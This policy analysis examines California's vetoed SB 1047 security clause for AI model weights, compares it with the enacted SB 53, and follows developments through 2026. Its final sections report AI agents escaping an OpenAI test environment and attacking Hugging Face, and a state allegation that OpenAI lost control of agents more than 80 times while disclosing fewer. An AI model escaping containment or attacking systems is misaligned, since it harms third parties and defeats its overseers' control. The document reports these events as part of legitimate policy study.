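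Andreessen Horowitz was right that the July text set no minimum cost for fine-tuning, but wrong that anyone who modified a covered model would be subject to the law. The duties fell on developers, and a company that fine-tuned a model became a developer only above the computing threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations. The August amendments added a $10 million minimum, which Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* described as permanent. The minimum would have made little difference at first, because if 10^26 operations cost $100 million, 3 × 10^25 already cost $30 million. It would mainly have protected companies that fine-tuned models if computing prices fell or the computing threshold was lowered.

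### Rules that apply before release

Andreessen Horowitz argued that technology regulation normally begins when a product reaches consumers, leaving companies free to do research and development before then. NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024) likewise complained that the bill "regulates model development instead of misuse". This principle suits most software, which rarely harms anyone outside the company until outsiders can use it, but it works badly for theft because a model's weights can be stolen before release. Ramaswamy added that federal law already makes it a crime to build weapons of mass destruction or carry out large cyberattacks. Those laws punish attackers but do not require developers to protect their weights, and a foreign intelligence service has little to fear from them.

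Legislators accepted part of the argument about timing. According to Calvin, the August amendments let developers specify their tests before release instead of before training, because developers might not be able to choose them in advance. Security measures do not depend on what the model turns out to be able to do, and the security clause still required them before training.

Ramaswamy also claimed that it was "impractical to know whether a model is covered" before training it. He said this about the shutdown duty, but it would apply equally to the security clause. Unlike the Chamber's earlier "catch-22", which concerned a model's capabilities, this objection is about size, which developers plan in advance. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per weight per token, so a model with 1 trillion weights trained on 20 trillion tokens would need about 1.2 × 10^26 operations.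 The developer also has to budget for the chips, and the bill accepted its reasonable assessment of the cost, based on prices when training started.

If a company planned a run of 0.9 × 10^26 operations and later extended it by a quarter, it would pass the threshold after the deadline for securing the model. The August amendments did not address this problem, though a careful company that close to the threshold would probably have secured the model anyway.

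### Vague terms and confidential plans

Andreessen Horowitz argued that the bill was vague, citing its definition of artificial intelligence and the phrase "reasonable assurance". Wiener had already defended the definition as similar to the one in President Biden's executive order on AI, and pointed out that the bill's thresholds excluded ordinary software no matter how broadly a court read the definition. The August amendments replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care", a familiar standard in negligence law. Removing the perjury penalty also weakened the firm's constitutional argument, because vague laws are most open to challenge when they carry criminal penalties.

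The security clause's standard of "reasonable" and "appropriate" protection could be criticized as vague, but the firm did not make that objection. SC Media's *Changes to controversial California AI safety bill fail to satisfy critics* reported a complaint that the requirements were "premature" because AI models lacked standardized security frameworks. The complaint persisted after the amendments, although developers could have borrowed much of what they needed from ordinary cybersecurity.

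Ramaswamy also objected in the letter that the bill did not protect the confidential information in companies' reports, so "competitors or bad actors" could get it through a public records request. A detailed account of how a company guards its weights would be useful to a thief. The final bill addressed this by exempting SSPs and audit reports held by the Attorney General from the state's public records law and letting developers redact the published copies.

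### Could attackers use the shutdown capability?

Andreessen Horowitz called the required shutdown capability a "kill switch" and compared it to a backdoor in encryption, a deliberate weakness that hackers can exploit as easily as the authorities can. If the comparison holds, the bill's requirement to build in a shutdown capability before training would have undermined its requirement to secure the model before training.

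The comparison to an encryption backdoor is weak because a backdoor lets an intruder read secrets, whereas a shutdown control only stops the model. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explained that developers could build the control into the hardware that runs a model, without adding anything to the model. Developers can already switch off their own servers, and so can an intruder who gains administrator access. Still, one control that stops every copy at once is an attractive target for someone who wants to disrupt the businesses or hospitals that rely on the model. The worry is more serious for another provision, which required operators of large computing clusters to be able to shut down their customers' resources, because the developer could not secure a control held by another company.

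The firm was right on a narrower point about the shutdown duty. Wiener had said the duty applied only to models within the developer's control, but the bill's text at the time put that limit only on derivatives, not on the covered model itself. The final version put it on both.

### Open-weight models

Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in open-source AI developers, argued that the bill favoured companies that keep their weights private. CalChamber (2024) quoted the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who feared that restrictions on open development would be a "death knell" for academic AI. Wiener answered that the shutdown duty did not apply to copies outside the developer's control, and the same was true of the security clause.

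That answers only part of the objection, because the rules on safeguards and release had no such limit. Suppose a company publishes a covered model and a stranger spends $50,000 fine-tuning it on data about biological weapons. The stranger has spent too little to count as a developer, so any duty under the bill remains with the company. The state would have to show that the company had broken a duty, for example by failing to take reasonable care, and the harm would count only if the model had materially enabled it. CalChamber was therefore wrong to claim that the company would be automatically liable. But because others can cheaply remove the safeguards from published weights, the company might have had to keep a sufficiently dangerous model unpublished to comply.

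Supporters could reply that nobody should publish such a model. Lofgren thought the evidence did not yet justify that precaution, citing a federal report from July 2024 that advised monitoring open-weight models instead of restricting them. The amendments did not resolve this disagreement about risk. Martin Casado, a general partner at Andreessen Horowitz, dismissed them as "window dressing", according to SC Media. That is an unfair description of the changes on perjury and fine-tuning costs, but a reasonable comment on open weights.

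The security clause was a small part of this dispute. Protecting an open-weight model until release is useful mainly because the developer might test the model and decide not to publish it.

### Other opponents

Nancy Pelosi, the former House speaker, called the bill "well-intentioned but ill informed", and eight other members of Congress urged Newsom to veto it (Brice, 2024, *Landmark bill aimed at reducing AI's potentially catastrophic danger*). One of the eight, Ro Khanna, worried that it would punish developers and stifle innovation (San Francisco Chronicle, 2024). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) called the bill's requirements premature and feared that they would duplicate federal work and discourage small businesses from using open models. The California Chamber's August alert focused on liability, customer checks and vague definitions. Neither chamber criticized the security clause.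 In a letter of 7 August, Lofgren backed the public computing cluster and the whistleblower protections but did not mention cybersecurity or the theft of weights. Her main technical complaint was that the bill relied on underdeveloped standards and evaluations to test for critical harm.

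## Newsom's veto and the disclosure law that followed

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) objected mainly to the bill's criteria for which models to regulate, and did not mention the security clause, model weights or theft. The decision may have been close. The Los Angeles Times reported in *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* that Newsom had said earlier that month that with a bill like this one "it depends on who the last person on the call was".

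### Newsom's objections

Newsom questioned whether a law should regulate models based on their cost and computing power rather than their actual risks. He argued that covering only the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialized models might prove equally or more dangerous.

This objection applies to the security clause, which would not have required a company to guard the weights of a $5 million model that could help design viruses. But this is a reason to protect more models, and the veto left the large ones without the requirement too. Cost is also more relevant to theft than to most other risks. A thief who copies a $200 million model gets something few others could afford to build, whereas many governments could pay for a $5 million model themselves. And because the requirement would have applied before training began, it had to depend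 on something the developer knew by then, such as the planned size and cost of the run.

Newsom next objected that the bill applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system, regardless of whether the system worked in high-risk settings, made critical decisions or used sensitive data. This is a reasonable objection to rules about how companies use AI, since a recipe assistant needs less scrutiny than a tool that sorts emergency patients, but it is weak against the security clause. A company might offer its model only as a recipe assistant, but someone who stole the weights could retrain them for cyberattacks. If the company had not released the model at all, there would be no deployment to assess. The clause also took risk into account by requiring protections appropriate to the particular model's risks.

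Finally, Newsom wanted adaptable rules based on "an empirical trajectory analysis", a study of how AI systems and their capabilities were developing. He cited the US AI Safety Institute's work on national security risks as an example of the right approach. SB 1047 already told developers to consider that institute's guidance, so what counted as reasonable security could have changed as the guidance did. A company also does not need a forecast of AI capabilities to know that it should log who copies its weights. Newsom's demand for evidence is more persuasive when a company must decide whether to spend $30 million or $300 million to keep out a foreign intelligence service, because the answer depends on how dangerous the model is likely to be.

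### What Newsom conceded

In his veto message, Newsom agreed with Senator Scott Wiener that California could not "wait for a major catastrophe to occur" before acting. He called for safety protocols, proactive guardrails, and clear and enforceable consequences for bad actors. His reasoning against waiting also supports securing a model before anyone can steal it.

Newsom also rejected OpenAI's main argument, that national security risks were a matter for the federal government. In his veto message, he disagreed with anyone who thought California had no role in regulating these risks. He wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did not act, but said it had to be based on evidence and science.

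### Wiener's response

In *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, published by his office, Senator Scott Wiener said Newsom had faulted the bill both for not going far enough and for going too far. Those criticisms are compatible, since a law can cover too few models and too many uses of them. Wiener's stronger complaint was that the governor's office had not raised these points while legislators could still amend the bill.

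Wiener called it "patently absurd" to suggest that the bill lacked an empirical basis, because leading AI researchers had helped to write it. Their involvement shows expert support for the bill, but it is not the kind of analysis Newsom had asked for. Wiener also warned that voluntary commitments "are not enforceable" and that companies now faced no binding restrictions from US policymakers. The remaining safeguards for model weights were the companies' promises to the White House and their own interest in guarding valuable property.

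Like Newsom, Wiener did not mention the security clause. The closest reference in the press release was to a survey in which 73% of AI researchers expressed "substantial" or "extreme" concern about AI falling into the hands of dangerous groups.

The legislature could have overridden the veto with a two-thirds vote in each house, or 27 votes in the Senate and 54 in the Assembly. The bill had passed the Senate with at least 29 votes but had received no more than 49 in the Assembly.

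### The working group and SB 53

On the day of the veto, Newsom announced that AI experts would help the state develop workable protections. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Jennifer Tour Chayes of UC Berkeley led this working group, according to *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, a September 2025 press release from Senator Scott Wiener's office. The California Chamber of Commerce had quoted Li's criticism in its case against SB 1047.

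The group published its final report on 17 June 2025. It recommended an approach it called "trust, but verify" and did not endorse any bill. It also found that, since its March draft, evidence had grown that AI models could help novices with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and that developers could lose control of the models.

Wiener based a new bill, SB 53, on the group's recommendations. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) called it "much narrower than its predecessor", with a "very light-touch approach" focused on transparency. To meet opponents' concerns, legislators had dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) also attributed the weakening to lobbying by the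 technology industry. The final Senate vote was 29-8 (LegiScan, *CA SB53*, 2025), and Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto.

### What SB 53 requires for model weights

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires each large developer to write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that describes how the developer manages catastrophic risks. The framework must cover ten subjects, including "cybersecurity practices to secure unreleased model weights" against unauthorized modification or transfer by insiders or outsiders.

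The law therefore deals with the same danger as the vetoed clause, but leaves the level of protection to the company.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (enacted) |
|---|---|---|
| Duty | Protect the model | Publish security practices and follow them |
| Standard | Reasonable, and appropriate to the model's risks | Set by the company |
| Timing | Before training | No deadline tied to the start of training |
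| Developers covered | Those training a model with more than 10^26 operations, at a computing cost above $100 million | Those training a model with more than 10^26 operations, with annual revenue above $500 million |
| Outside audit | Every year | Not required |
| Reporting stolen weights | Within 72 hours, if the theft demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm | Within 15 days, if the theft caused death or bodily injury |
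| Remedy without harm or an imminent threat | Court order | Penalty of up to $1 million per violation |
| Maximum penalty after harm | 10% of computing cost, then 30% | $1 million per violation |

The Attorney General can seek a penalty if a company breaks its own security promises, but not if it made only minimal promises and kept them. The committee confirmed that the law sets no particular standard and only requires developers to explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks.

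This gives a company some reason to keep its commitments vague. Publication partly counters that incentive, because customers, journalists and competitors can compare frameworks, and a company that materially changes its framework must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. But the law also lets a company redact whatever would endanger its cybersecurity, and it would probably redact the section on protecting weights most.

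Basing coverage on revenue instead of training cost changes who must comply. Suppose a startup raises $2 billion, spends $1 billion training a single model and earns $50 million a year. SB 1047's security clause would have applied to it, but SB 53 does not require it to have a framework, even though its weights would be as attractive to a thief as a larger company's. On the other hand, SB 53 would still cover a developer with enough revenue if cheaper computing brought the cost of training such a model below SB 1047's $100 million threshold.

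A company that has never trained a frontier model becomes a "frontier developer" only when it begins to train one, so the law does not require it to have defences ready beforehand. An established large developer should already have a framework when its next run starts. Even then, the law defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations, so a company whose half-trained model was stolen could argue, as under SB 1047, that the copy did not yet count.

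The law's reporting rule is much weaker than SB 1047's. If a foreign intelligence service copied a company's weights and used them quietly, the company would not have to tell the state unless someone died or was hurt, and it might never be able to connect an injury to the stolen copy. Employees responsible for managing these risks can report a breach of the framework to the Attorney General, and the law protects them from retaliation. Without audits, the state depends heavily on these employees to learn whether a company is guarding its weights as promised.

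SB 53's maximum penalty is far lower than SB 1047's, but the state can seek a penalty without showing harm or an imminent threat. SB 53 does not authorize the Attorney General to seek court orders, although it leaves remedies under other laws intact.

### Who supported SB 53

Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53 on 8 September 2025, the first large AI company to do so. It preferred federal rules, but said AI would keep advancing without "consensus in Washington". It also argued that, without the bill, companies under competitive pressure might cut back their safety programs and disclose less about them. Anthropic said SB 53 relied on disclosure instead of the "prescriptive technical mandates that plagued last year's efforts". Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told KQED that the "precise tests" in SB 1047 would have been too rigid and soon outdated.

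That criticism does not apply well to the security clause, which did not prescribe any technique. SB 53 is close to what Anthropic proposed in July 2024, but Anthropic's proposal relied on the threat of liability if a defective plan contributed to a catastrophe. Wiener's office said that SB 53 "does not impose any new liability" for harm caused by AI. A company with a weak security plan therefore has less to fear under SB 53 than it would have had under Anthropic's proposal, although victims could still sue under existing law.

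The committee's summary listed the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress as opponents, while the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups wanted further amendments. The summary did not list OpenAI or Andreessen Horowitz on either side. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) nevertheless described SB 53 as a law OpenAI had opposed.

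SB 53 partly accommodates companies that want a single national standard. California's Office of Emergency Services can let a developer follow an equivalent federal rule on reporting incidents instead of the state's, but the law offers no such option for security practices. The law also overrides city and county rules adopted since the start of 2025 on how these developers manage catastrophic risk.

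### The law in December 2026

No state appears to have enacted a direct duty to protect model weights like the one Newsom vetoed. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups New York's RAISE Act and an Illinois law with California's as laws built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. That suggests New York and Illinois also rely mainly on companies' own plans. A June 2026 federal executive order called for a framework giving the government early access to the most capable models, but the framework is voluntary, so it does not require companies to secure their weights.

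The first dispute over SB 53 came in February 2026, when Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that a watchdog group had accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied.

In a more serious incident in July, AI agents (programs that use a model to carry out tasks with little supervision) got out of an OpenAI test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported that SB 53 did not apply and that Wiener considered this a mistake. Under SB 53, a developer's loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, and other kinds of incident also have demanding conditions.

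In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, saying it should "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, 2026). In September, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety rules that revived parts of SB 1047, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026).

### California's suit against OpenAI

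Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that hundreds of agents took part in the attack, which lasted about two and a half days, and that OpenAI learned of it only when Hugging Face told the company days later. It also alleges that OpenAI removes safeguards from its models while training and experimenting with them, and that it missed or ignored signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped. If these allegations are true, the danger arose during development, which Andreessen Horowitz had wanted to leave unregulated.

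OpenAI disputes that it deserves to be singled out. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that every major AI lab had identified the same challenge and that OpenAI had strengthened its safeguards since July (*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026).

The headings of the complaint cite California's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law, not SB 53. Bonta accuses OpenAI of misleading the public and breaking its own internal policies, which is close to what SB 53 prohibits. He probably used the older laws because they let a court order the company to change its practices, whereas SB 53 provides only modest penalties. A few days earlier, four advocacy groups had sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX under the Unfair Competition Law in the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations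 of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026).

California therefore still had some power over how companies develop AI after the veto. But the state went to court four months after the attack, and it had trouble finding out what had happened. *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (Xinhua, 2026) reports the state's allegation that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of agents more than 80 times, but had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the state's complaint that OpenAI had answered subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information". SB 1047 would have let the Attorney General obtain the company's full SSP and audit reports before anything went wrong, although nobody can know whether they would have revealed the problem or led the state to act.

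The penalties may also be small. Bonta is seeking $2,500 for each violation by each of two defendants. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each per defendant, the total would be $400,000. It could be far higher if the court counted a violation for every customer OpenAI misled. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations.

SB 1047's testing and shutdown duties would have been more relevant to the Hugging Face attack than its security clause, because the attack was not a theft of weights. A lawsuit after the fact would probably work less well against theft than against an attack like this one. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion and raised the alarm, but if a spy copied a developer's weights, there might be no outside victim to notice.
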